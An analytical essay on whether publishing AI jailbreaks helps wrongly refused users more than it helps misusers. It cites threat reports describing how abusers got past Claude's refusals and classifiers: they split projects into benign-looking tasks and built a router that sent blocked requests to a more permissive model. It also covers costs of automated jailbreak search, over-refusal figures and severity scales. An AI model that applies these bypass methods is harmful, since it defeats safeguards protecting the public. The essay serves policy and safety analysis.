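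Anthropic's report describes an Iranian case in which an abuser used free Claude accounts to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The abuser got further by dividing the project into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development, which Claude refused less consistently. This took patience and some knowledge of programming, but no special prompt.

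In a third case, the abusers sent refused requests to a different model. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers knew their customers disliked the blocks, so they built a system that passed sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the system's later code, after the developers described it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

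The platform's customers had the same complaint as the wrongly refused users in the argument for publication, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Whether they were legitimate users depends on the purpose of their research, which Anthropic couldn't establish. The research was suspicious because a military institute was due to carry out work that the application presented as civilian. These researchers managed without a published jailbreak, though one would have helped them as much as it would a wrongly refused student.

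In a fourth case, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in a month. Anthropic describes the workflow in some detail, but doesn't say whether Claude ever refused to take part or how the group responded if it did.

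Such gaps are common. The report contains about three dozen cases, leaving aside rival companies that copied Claude's abilities. By a rough count, half of the case descriptions don't mention whether Claude refused anything, including those of all five main hacking cases. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 67.3% as the share that used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic's analysis matches each account's behaviour to known hacking tactics, so it shows what people did with the model more than how they got it to cooperate.

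Published jailbreaks don't appear in the reports, but this is weak evidence that misusers don't use them, because a developer has good reason not to advertise a method that works. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable and new, and says they aren't typical, so someone who pasted a well-known prompt into a chatbot and got one harmful answer would probably not be included.

There is also evidence that attackers use whatever tools and information are public. Several of the operations ran on PentAGI, a freely available framework for automated hacking, or on similar tools. One extortionist appeared to collect other people's reports of security flaws to study his targets. Such people would probably also use a published jailbreak that worked.

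Many serious misusers are not experts in the crimes they commit, although the strong form of the argument for publication also assumes that they are experts who can write their own jailbreaks. Anthropic (2025) reported that criminals with few technical skills were using AI for work such as developing ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. In the 2026 report, a single French-speaking activist used stolen access to Claude to get into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Such people can gain a great deal from a model's help, but they may not need a published jailbreak to get it. Even untrained participants often wrote working jailbreaks for the older chatbots that Yu and colleagues tested.

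### Harm by ordinary customers

Threat reports concentrate on spies, gangs and companies, but most customers who misuse a chatbot are probably none of these. Some of the harm they can do takes little skill. Fraud, harassment and sexual images of real people all have identifiable victims, but a jailbreak matters more for some of these than for others.

Fraudsters often need no jailbreak, because the text they want looks harmless. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the "people" were Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans and paid to continue. The studio's instructions to the model read like those for any role-playing app. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which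 a user disclosed a serious illness. No single exchange showed that the studio was charging people under false pretences, so a filter that checked one exchange at a time had little reason to block any of them.

OpenAI's cases look similar. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes romance scams and fake legal services that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a scam network apparently based in Cambodia used AI to do its existing work faster and more accurately. These were organised businesses, but a lone con artist needs the same affectionate messages and official-looking letters. A published jailbreak would add little to what a fraudster can already get with ordinary requests.

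A request for a sexual image of a real person is different because the harm is clear from the request itself. A system can refuse it without guessing the user's purpose, so the user has to get past the refusal or find another tool. That user may be a teenager who has a classmate's photograph and is unlikely to spend days devising a jailbreak but could easily copy one. Using the result takes no skill either. Someone who gets instructions for making a weapon still has to make it, and most people would fail, whereas the image does harm as soon as someone shares it, and blocking the jailbreak a month later does not undo that harm.

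A popular shared jailbreak may therefore do more harm here than among professional criminals, but nobody has published a good measure of that harm. Anthropic's report doesn't measure it because Claude doesn't generate images and the report's seven categories of harm don't include sexual abuse. The chat logs come from text systems, and no study of them counted requests about real, named people. The WildChat counts suggest that methods for getting sexual material spread well. Unless a separate safeguard protects real people, a method that produces sexual material about an invented couple will probably work for a former partner too.

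Harassment falls between the two. Anyone can write one cruel message without help, and a request for an insulting joke can pass as harmless fun. AI helps more when a harasser wants to send many messages or find personal details. Working alone, the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report built a search engine and loaded it with tens of millions of stolen records, so that anyone could look up members of a political movement by name. There is no sign in accounts of the case that a published jailbreak was involved. Few of the published cases involve ordinary harassers, such as stalkers and abusive former partners.

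### What AI help gave novices in a laboratory

The worst harms that safeguards are meant to prevent involve biological weapons. A jailbreak can't get more help from a model than the model is able to give, so it matters how much models help beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or ordinary internet resources while attempting practical laboratory tasks in dual-use synthetic biology. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and either had at most ten participants or covered short tasks.

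The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. Of those with AI help, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without. That is about four people against five, too small a difference to be meaningful. The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. A typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed with a model's help, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made beginners about a quarter less successful or more than two and a half times as successful.

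The researchers registered their plan in advance and fixed their analysis before they knew who had been in which group, so selective reporting is a less likely explanation for the result. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. If that still held, a jailbreak that unblocked biology questions would help a novice little, however many people copied it.

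The result may not hold in 2026, partly because the models have improved. Anthropic says that tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that the evidence for current models is no longer certain. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The earlier trial could also have missed a moderate effect, since a change in the success rate is hard to detect when only about one person in 17 succeeds.

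The trial also studied beginners, and an experienced scientist may make better use of the same help. In another case from Anthropic's report, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks with Claude planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest for all of it. Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical. A published jailbreak for a stronger model could have provided more than clerical help to a person who already seemed to have the laboratory and the virus samples. Anthropic had some interest in its conclusion because it was judging its own safeguards, though the older models' limits are consistent with the trial.

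Even strong models sometimes help without any jailbreak. In about an hour, another customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The value of a published jailbreak to a misuser depends on how hard it would be to find one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that testers could jailbreak every leading system they tried. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. It also varied by subject, at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

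*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, reports tests of four models under identical conditions. The researchers built software that automatically recombined the components of known jailbreaks, then ran several hundred thousand prompts in subjects that included chemical, biological and cyber attacks. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and calculated what an attacker using the same software would pay to find one.

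| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested, $24 for cyber alone |

These figures measure difficulty, not market prices. They apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and puts in little effort, and an expert could find many more jailbreaks for some models. The test also wouldn't register a narrow technique like Amazon's.

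The prices allow a rough calculation of what a misuser gains when someone publishes a jailbreak for a well-defended model. Suppose a job is worth *S* to the misuser if the strong model does it and *W* if a weak model does it. Finding a jailbreak costs *C* for the strong model and *c* for the weak one. Without publication, the misuser picks the best of three options: breaking the strong model, which leaves *S* − *C*; breaking the weak one, which leaves *W* − *c*; or giving up, which leaves nothing. With a free jailbreak for the strong model, the misuser gets *S*. The gain from publication is therefore the smallest of *C*, *S* − *W* + *c*, and *S*.

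The next table uses FAR.AI's figures of $14,000 for *C* and $58 for *c*, with invented values for the jobs.

| Job | Worth with the strong model | Worth with the weak model | Gain from a free jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models do it equally well | $1,000 | $1,000 | $58 |
| The strong model does it better | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,058 |
| Only the strong model does it well | $50,000 | $1,000 | $14,000 |

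A published jailbreak for the strong model saves a misuser only the effort of breaking the weak one if the job is routine, but the whole cost of the search if the job needs the strong model. FAR.AI estimates that this search costs at least $14,000, so the saving in the last row could be larger.

The calculation assumes the misuser can search. Most people don't have the software and wouldn't know how to build it, so they couldn't run either search at any realistic price. If they have no other tool, a free jailbreak is worth *S* to them, the full value of the job. The same published prompt can therefore save a professional $58 and give an unskilled customer something they could not otherwise have had. But $14,000 is a small sum for a government or a large criminal group, so a high price mainly keeps out people with modest means.

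Publication can affect misuse even though prices are already low. Some of the components that worked against the weaker models came from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI says anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs so little partly because other people had already published the pieces. A new publication may likewise make the next jailbreak cheaper, even after the developer has blocked the original.

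The saving also ends when the jailbreak stops working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this isn't independent support for the leaderboard, but it fits what happened to the jailbreaks shared in 2023.

### Whether open-weight models make jailbreaks unnecessary

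Supporters of publication can argue that misusers don't need jailbreaks, because they can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The developer can't withdraw the files or ban the user, and it never sees the requests. If such a model can do what the misuser wants, a jailbreak for a commercial chatbot adds only convenience.

Some evidence suggests that misusers have alternatives to jailbreaking closed models. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In Anthropic's report, a consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on models installed on its own computers. Banning the consultant's account stopped the design work, but the system kept running. Google also found underground markets selling AI tools for phishing and malware, so buyers don't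 have to set up their own.

The argument depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, based on outside data, and found that it had narrowed over two years. Estimates from 2026 are similar or slightly shorter, at about four months in general and four to seven months on cyber tasks for two leading Chinese models. By the 2026 estimates, an open-weight model downloaded in October can do roughly what the best closed model could do between March and June.

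For low-end misuse, a delay of a few months hardly matters. Models from a year or more ago could already write phishing emails, flirt with strangers and produce simple malware. Anyone who wants these things can get them from an open-weight model, so a new jailbreak for Fable 5 would add almost nothing. The exception is again the customer without skills, who can paste a prompt into a chatbot on a phone but may lack the knowledge or the computer needed to download and run a capable model. WNYC's report on free models that never refuse suggests that this difference in difficulty is shrinking.

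The argument is weaker for frontier models, and misusers' behaviour suggests that they know it. They go to considerable trouble to reach the best closed models even though open-weight ones are free to download. The virologists' platform disguised its traffic to reach Claude, and its operator returned within days of the first bans. A Chinese researcher building software for jamming radar ran a model on an internal network but still used Claude. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to access an unreleased version of Claude. Cost may explain part of this, since stolen access is free and running a large model is not, but these people evidently didn't regard an open-weight model as an equal substitute.

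Strong safeguards seem to push some misusers towards weaker models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable 5's cyber skills by collecting its answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because of the safeguards and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model, which its staff thought less well protected. Apart from one such copying campaign, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in its cases. However, Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months covered, so the lack of cases is weaker evidence than it seems. If the safeguards kept these people away, a published universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would give them capabilities they wanted and couldn't get.

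Copying of this kind may also help explain why the gap is short. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, and warns that its safeguards don't carry over to models trained this way. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a reason to stress the danger. If the gap keeps closing, a jailbreak will give misusers an advantage over downloadable models for less time.

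How much a few months matter depends on the harm. In cybersecurity they can be decisive, because an attacker who finds a flaw before the defenders do can exploit it until they fix it. In May 2026 Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the flaw.

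Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak on the day a new model comes out, and the developer takes two months to block it. If an open-weight model matches the new one after four to seven months, attackers get two months of help that they could not have downloaded. They then have another two to five months to exploit the software flaws they found before anyone with an open-weight model can find the same ones. Defenders could also use the jailbreak in those first two months, but they have to patch every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

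## When a published jailbreak does more good than harm

A published jailbreak helps some wrongly refused users and some misusers, and the developer's response can also harm everyone else. One way to compare these effects is to express them all in hours. With the invented numbers below, customers lose about 20 times as much time to the developer's fix as refused users save, before counting any misuse. Publication does more good than harm mainly when the jailbreak unlocks nothing dangerous and the developer's response adds few false refusals.

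### Gains and losses in one unit

The net benefit of publishing a jailbreak is the time that wrongly refused users save while the method works, minus the harm from the misuse it adds, minus the time that all users lose to the false refusals that the fix adds. In symbols:

net benefit = (*N* × *r* × *w* × *t*) − (*A* × *H*) − (*V* × *p* × *f* × *t*)

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's safeguards block 1,000,000 harmless requests a week (*N*). Someone publishes a jailbreak that gets 2% of those requests answered (*r*), works for two weeks (*w*) and saves 10 minutes per answered request (*t*). In total, the jailbreak gets 40,000 requests answered and saves about 6,700 hours.

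The company then changes its filter to stop the method. The new filter wrongly refuses an extra 0.1% (*p*) of the 100 million requests the company receives each week (*V*), and the company takes eight weeks (*f*) to correct this. The result is 800,000 extra false refusals and about 133,000 hours lost.

The 10 minutes applies to both rescued and newly refused requests, so changing it to one minute or one hour leaves the ratio at 20 to 1. The ratio changes only if rescued requests are worth more. They would have to save an average of 200 minutes each to make up for the fix. Some would save that much, because people with a lot at stake are more likely to look for a jailbreak, but an average that high seems unlikely.

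The fix can also be much narrower. If it adds 0.005 percentage points of false refusals, or one in every 20,000 requests, it wrongly blocks 40,000 requests over eight weeks, the same number of wrongly refused requests that the jailbreak got answered. Below that rate, publication saves more time than it wastes, again before counting misuse.

If we leave out the fix and assume that publication leads to 50 attempts at misuse (*A*) that would not otherwise have happened, the 6,700 hours saved would offset an average harm (*H*) of about 133 hours per attempt, a little over three working weeks. If the average attempt did more damage than that, publication would do more harm than good, even though there would be 800 rescued requests for every attempt at misuse and about 99.9% of uses would be legitimate.

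The average includes attempts that fail. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, the break-even harm for each success would be about 13,300 hours, or between six and seven years of full-time work. A scam that emptied someone's pension could do that much harm, though most scams wouldn't.

Some people will reject adding up benefits and harms across people in this way. Saving 40,000 people ten minutes each may not justify one person's ruin, especially since the victim gets none of the saved time. Hours are also a poor measure of some benefits, such as what a frightened patient gains from an answer in the middle of the night.

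The result also depends on what would have happened without publication. If the person who found the jailbreak would otherwise have kept quiet, all the false refusals caused by the fix count as harm from publication. If they would have reported it privately, the company would probably have changed its filter anyway, and publication adds only the extra false refusals that come from a broader or more hurried fix.

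Publicity could also make the company loosen its filter. If it led the company to cut false refusals by 0.1 percentage points for eight weeks, users would gain 133,000 hours, far more than the jailbreak saved them directly. The strongest argument for publication may therefore be that it puts pressure on the developer. In cybersecurity, though, Anthropic first responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak by adding a stricter filter.

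### Which inputs have evidence

Some of these inputs have a little evidence behind them, but the inputs for misuse have almost none.

| Input | Invented value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 1% of all requests | Some. One classifier for a single subject flagged 0.05% of traffic, and fallbacks occurred in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions |
| Share that the method rescues | 2% | A guess. The seven best-known prompts reached at most 0.6% of WildChat's users |
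| Working life of the method | 2 weeks | Some. Many prompts shared in 2023 worked for months |
| Time saved or lost per request | 10 minutes | Mostly a guess |
| Rise in false refusals | 0.1 points | Weak. Anthropic admitted a rise but gave no size |
| Duration of the rise | 8 weeks | Some. The Fable 5 case suggests two to four months |
| Added attempts at misuse | 50 | A guess |
| Average harm per attempt | None set | None |

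One indirect check on the 0.1 points is the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week, which wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. A developer that added such a detector to its existing filters would wrongly flag somewhat less than an additional 0.1%, because the detector and the filters would sometimes flag the same request. To break even, a fix would have to be about 20 times more precise.

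The loss from a blocked request is easier to estimate when a weaker model answers instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that it answered itself, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%, apparently of the same tasks. If so, handing over 100 tasks would mean about seven fewer successes. If a success is worth two hours, the average loss is a little over eight minutes per task, close to the invented ten. The loss would be smaller for a simple question and larger for a user who gets no answer.

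The next table changes the inputs that favour publication most.

| Change to the example | Hours saved | Hours lost to the fix | Hours lost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,700 | 133,000 | 20 |
| The method works for 17 weeks | 57,000 | 133,000 | 2.4 |
| It also rescues 10% of blocked requests | 283,000 | 133,000 | 0.5 |

A jailbreak that works for a long time and has many users can save more time than it takes to fix. But the same conditions help misusers. If misusers make 50 extra attempts in two weeks, they make 425 in 17 weeks at the same rate. Also, when more refused users can find a method, so can more misusers.

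The two misuse inputs are hard to estimate partly because researchers usually measure something else. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it occurs and assessing its consequences. A model's success at a hacking task identifies a hazard and covers only part of the frequency, but many papers treat it as direct evidence of risk. Likewise, a demonstration that a jailbroken model can write an exploit doesn't provide a value for *A* or *H*.

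*A* is probably above zero for some jailbreaks, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in hacking. But *A* covers only misuse that would not have happened anyway, so it depends on how easily misusers can get the same help elsewhere. In tests that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Publishing one more for either model would add little to *A*, but publishing one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the tests found none, could add much more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

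Rare catastrophes could determine whether publication does more good than harm. Suppose one attempt in a million led to an attack that killed 1,000 people, each losing 40 years of life. The loss would be about 350 million hours, or 350 hours per attempt, well above the break-even of 133. Nobody can estimate a probability that small from the available evidence. In biology, a defender of publication would have to show that the probability is close to zero.

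False refusals also add up when jailbreaks are published often. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Developers will therefore have to keep fixing jailbreaks. If someone published one every four weeks, and each fix raised the false refusal rate by 0.1 points for eight weeks, two of these increases would always overlap, and users would face a permanent rise of 0.2 points.

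### Why a method cannot tell its users apart

A published jailbreak works the same way for a nurse, a bored teenager and an extortionist. A developer can consider more than the request, such as who holds the account and what they have asked before, but someone who publishes a jailbreak can't attach such conditions to it.

Anthropic says that in security work such as breaking into a system to test it, the difference between legitimate and harmful cases is who does the work and with what authorisation. In biology, it says, sophisticated misusers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

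Even a crude filter blocks harmful requests more often than harmless ones. The filter in the earlier example caught 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless ones, so it was 190 times as likely to block a harmful request as a harmless one. A jailbreak that gets past the filter removes this difference for anyone who uses it.

The publisher of a jailbreak can't choose who benefits from it, but can learn something about what it unlocks. If the output gives an attacker nothing new, it matters much less who uses the jailbreak.

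### What a jailbreak unlocks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks as minor, narrow harmful or universal, based on both how dangerous the output is and how many kinds of output the method unlocks. When deciding whether to publish a jailbreak, it helps to look first at the most dangerous output it unlocks.

Some jailbreaks unblock only the safety margin, which is work that is probably harmless but refused as a precaution, such as debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works. A skilled attacker gains almost nothing from these jailbreaks, so *A* × *H* is close to zero, and whether publishing them does more good than harm depends on how many false refusals the fix adds.

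It is hard to be sure that publishing a jailbreak will do more good than harm. Someone who uses one to get code debugged may never have tried it on clearly harmful requests. To find out whether it works on those, they would have to try it, and even if it failed a few times, it might still work with different wording. So a person who publishes a method in good faith, thinking that it only fixes a false refusal, may be wrong.

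Other jailbreaks unblock dual-use tasks, such as writing exploits or gaining more control over a computer than an account should have. Anthropic says these tasks have a high potential for harm but are also part of security professionals' daily work. These jailbreaks can save professionals a lot of time and can also enable a lot of misuse, and the share of each is unknown.

Supporters of publication can point to computer security. Anthropic notes that security specialists have long regarded finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly as a net benefit, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. This argument fits jailbreaks less well, because a published jailbreak doesn't show the people at risk what to repair, as a report of a software flaw does. The AI company learns what to repair, but a hospital or shop doesn't learn which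 of its systems an attacker will target with the model's help.

This group also changes over time. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk only if other widely available models can do it. As those models improve, the same jailbreak can go from unlocking dual-use work to unlocking work in the safety margin. A jailbreak that would be dangerous to publish when a model comes out may be nearly harmless a year later.

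**Clearly harmful output** includes ransomware, software that wipes computers, and sabotage of power or water supplies. Anthropic says its prohibited uses all offer far more to attackers than to defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for avoiding detection. Even so, few wrongly refused users need such output, and the potential harm is large. Publishing a jailbreak that produces it would probably do more harm than good, even if the fix has no downsides.

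A universal jailbreak unlocks all of this at once. It would be the most useful kind for wrongly refused users, because a single prompt would work for a pharmacist, a novelist and a programmer. It would help misusers in the same way. However common its harmless uses are, it isn't a safety-margin jailbreak, because it also makes the most dangerous output available to everyone who uses it.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

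AI companies have begun to grade jailbreaks in a similar way. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which has five levels from CJS-0 ("None" or "Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). The precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

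- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that significantly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and an attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
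- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The rater adds the scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rater can then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software, or a weakness that will take a long time to fix.

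If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, its capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0, however many people know the method. If the gain is above zero, publishing the method raises its discoverability to the maximum, which increases the total severity score even though the method hasn't changed.

Anthropic illustrates the capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would have no capability gain today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

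The zero rule partly supports the argument for publication, because it treats some public jailbreaks as harmless. But it is too easy to satisfy when the attacker is unskilled. Anthropic asks whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices", whereas a published prompt may matter most to people who couldn't use the existing tools. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the test as also covering techniques that materially reduce the expertise, time or money an attacker needs, which leaves some room to count novices.

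The other situation is when a competitor has weak safeguards. Other companies' models count as existing tools, so a jailbreak of a well-protected model scores lower if a poorly protected one will do the same job. FAR.AI's tests show how much safeguards can differ between models. The lower score is correct for any single jailbreak, since an attacker could switch models. But if every company scores jailbreaks this way, each could treat its own as minor because of the others' weaknesses.

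Anthropic also plans to use the rating to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, and says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This is sensible for a dangerous jailbreak. But publication raises the score, which will tend to shorten the time that wrongly refused users can benefit from the jailbreak and may lead to a broader fix.

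### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework and asked for public comments until 21 December. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists the framework's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which closely match Anthropic's axes. The framework also covers cybersecurity.

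Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a framework in which raters grade each factor from zero to three, and capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The ceiling should limit how far publicity alone can raise the rating of a jailbreak that gives attackers little. In Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can still get a high total from the other axes.

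The table applies both scales to three imaginary jailbreaks, one for each kind of output. The ratings are illustrative, except the CJS-4, which follows an example that Anthropic rated.

| | Gets blocked code debugged | Gets working exploits for hard-to-find flaws | Gets any kind of malware or attack tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Safety margin | Dual-use work | Clearly harmful output |
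| Capability gain | Zero on both scales | Above zero, and high if no other tool can do it | Top or near the top on both |
| Effect of publication on discoverability | None in the draft, because scoring has stopped | Rises to the maximum | Rises to the maximum |
| Level in Anthropic's draft | CJS-0, private or public | CJS-1 or higher, and more severe if public | CJS-4 if public |
| Likely benefit to refused users | Large | Large for a few specialists | Small, unless it also unlocks harmless work |

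Mitchell reports that Anthropic's example for the last column is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. At the other end, Anthropic gave CJS-0 to a jailbreak that produces an example of SQL injection, a standard attack on website databases that appears in ordinary tutorials.

Publishing a jailbreak rated CJS-0 can still do more harm than good. The jailbreak in the first column adds no capability, so misuse is negligible, but the company might respond with a filter that blocks many other programmers. In the worked example, the harm from that filter alone was 20 times the benefit of the jailbreak.

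### What the scales leave out

Neither scale covers the bottom row of the table. They don't measure how many wrongly refused users benefit or how many false refusals a fix will add. Two public jailbreaks that gave attackers the same help would get the same rating, even if one got a million wrongly refused requests answered and the other got none.

Leaving out benefits is reasonable for a scale that helps companies decide which jailbreak to examine first. CVSS doesn't measure the benefits of software flaws either, and most flaws have none. The omission becomes a problem if someone uses the rating to judge whether a jailbreak should be published, or to choose a fix without considering what the fix will block.

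The same organisations do consider benefits elsewhere. Anthropic categorises security requests partly by how much each activity helps defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that firms must also weigh the benefits their models give defenders, because many cyber capabilities are dual use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests considering whether a capability may also strengthen the defence.

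Both scales also leave out much of the harm that ordinary people suffer, because they cover only cybersecurity. Anthropic lists fraud and scams without a cyber element as outside the scope of the relevant classifiers. A jailbreak that produced sexual images of real people, or that helped someone design a pathogen, would need a different scale.

Resilient Cyber raises a further objection from experience with CVSS, which measures how serious a software flaw could be but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Security teams now supplement severity scores with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. A jailbreak rating has the same limitation as CVSS. The same method is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's computers than against a customer service chatbot. The article adds that companies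 will face doubts about their credibility if they own the scale that rates their own products, and suggests that an independent standards group should run it.

Something similar for published jailbreaks would help fill in the missing inputs. A developer can search its logs for a known prompt, count the accounts that use it, and check a sample of their requests. This would give a rough estimate of the share of uses that unlock only the safety margin, though it wouldn't reveal every user's purpose. The developer could also run the new filter on past traffic before switching it on, to count how many more requests it would block.

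Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark scores models separately for risky answers and over-refusal, using more than 1,010 hostile prompts written by experts, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A tester could run a published jailbreak on these pairs and count separately the harmless and harmful prompts that the model answers only when jailbroken. Running the pairs again after the developer's fix would show how many harmless prompts the model had started to refuse.

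## Other remedies for a wrongly refused user

A remedy for a wrongly refused user, like a repair, replacement or refund for a faulty product, should reach the person with the complaint, last long enough to be useful, be lawful to use and not harm anyone else. Published jailbreaks do badly on all of these criteria except lawfulness, which is unclear. Most wrongly refused users have better options, though none is available to all of them.

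### How published jailbreaks do as a remedy

The best-known prompts of 2023 reached few users, and most of those Shen and colleagues tested had nearly stopped working by the end of that year. Other customers can lose time because of the developer's fix, and misusers can copy the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether the methods came from public posts.

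Whether most users may use a jailbreak depends more on the developer's terms than on criminal law. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protection some companies promise security researchers may not clearly apply. A customer who only wants a harmless answer has a better excuse, but a developer who sees a known jailbreak in the logs can't easily tell that customer from someone seeking harmful outputs. OpenAI has said it may ban users who keep trying to get round its policies. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many wrongly refused customers have lost accounts this way.

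Even a small risk of a ban can make a jailbreak not worth using. Suppose it saves ten minutes, as in the earlier example, and losing the account would mean spending 20 hours redoing lost work and moving to another service. On average, the user loses time if more than one use in 120 leads to a ban. The consumer argument is mainly about people who depend on a chatbot for their work, and they have more to lose than people who use one for fun.

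### The comparison with phones

Unlike AI jailbreaking, phone jailbreaking has an explicit, though partial, legal exemption in the US. Copyright law there generally forbids bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, including the software on a phone, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2010 the Librarian exempted people who jailbreak their phones to run lawfully obtained apps. Later rounds renewed the exemption and extended it to devices such as tablets and smart televisions.

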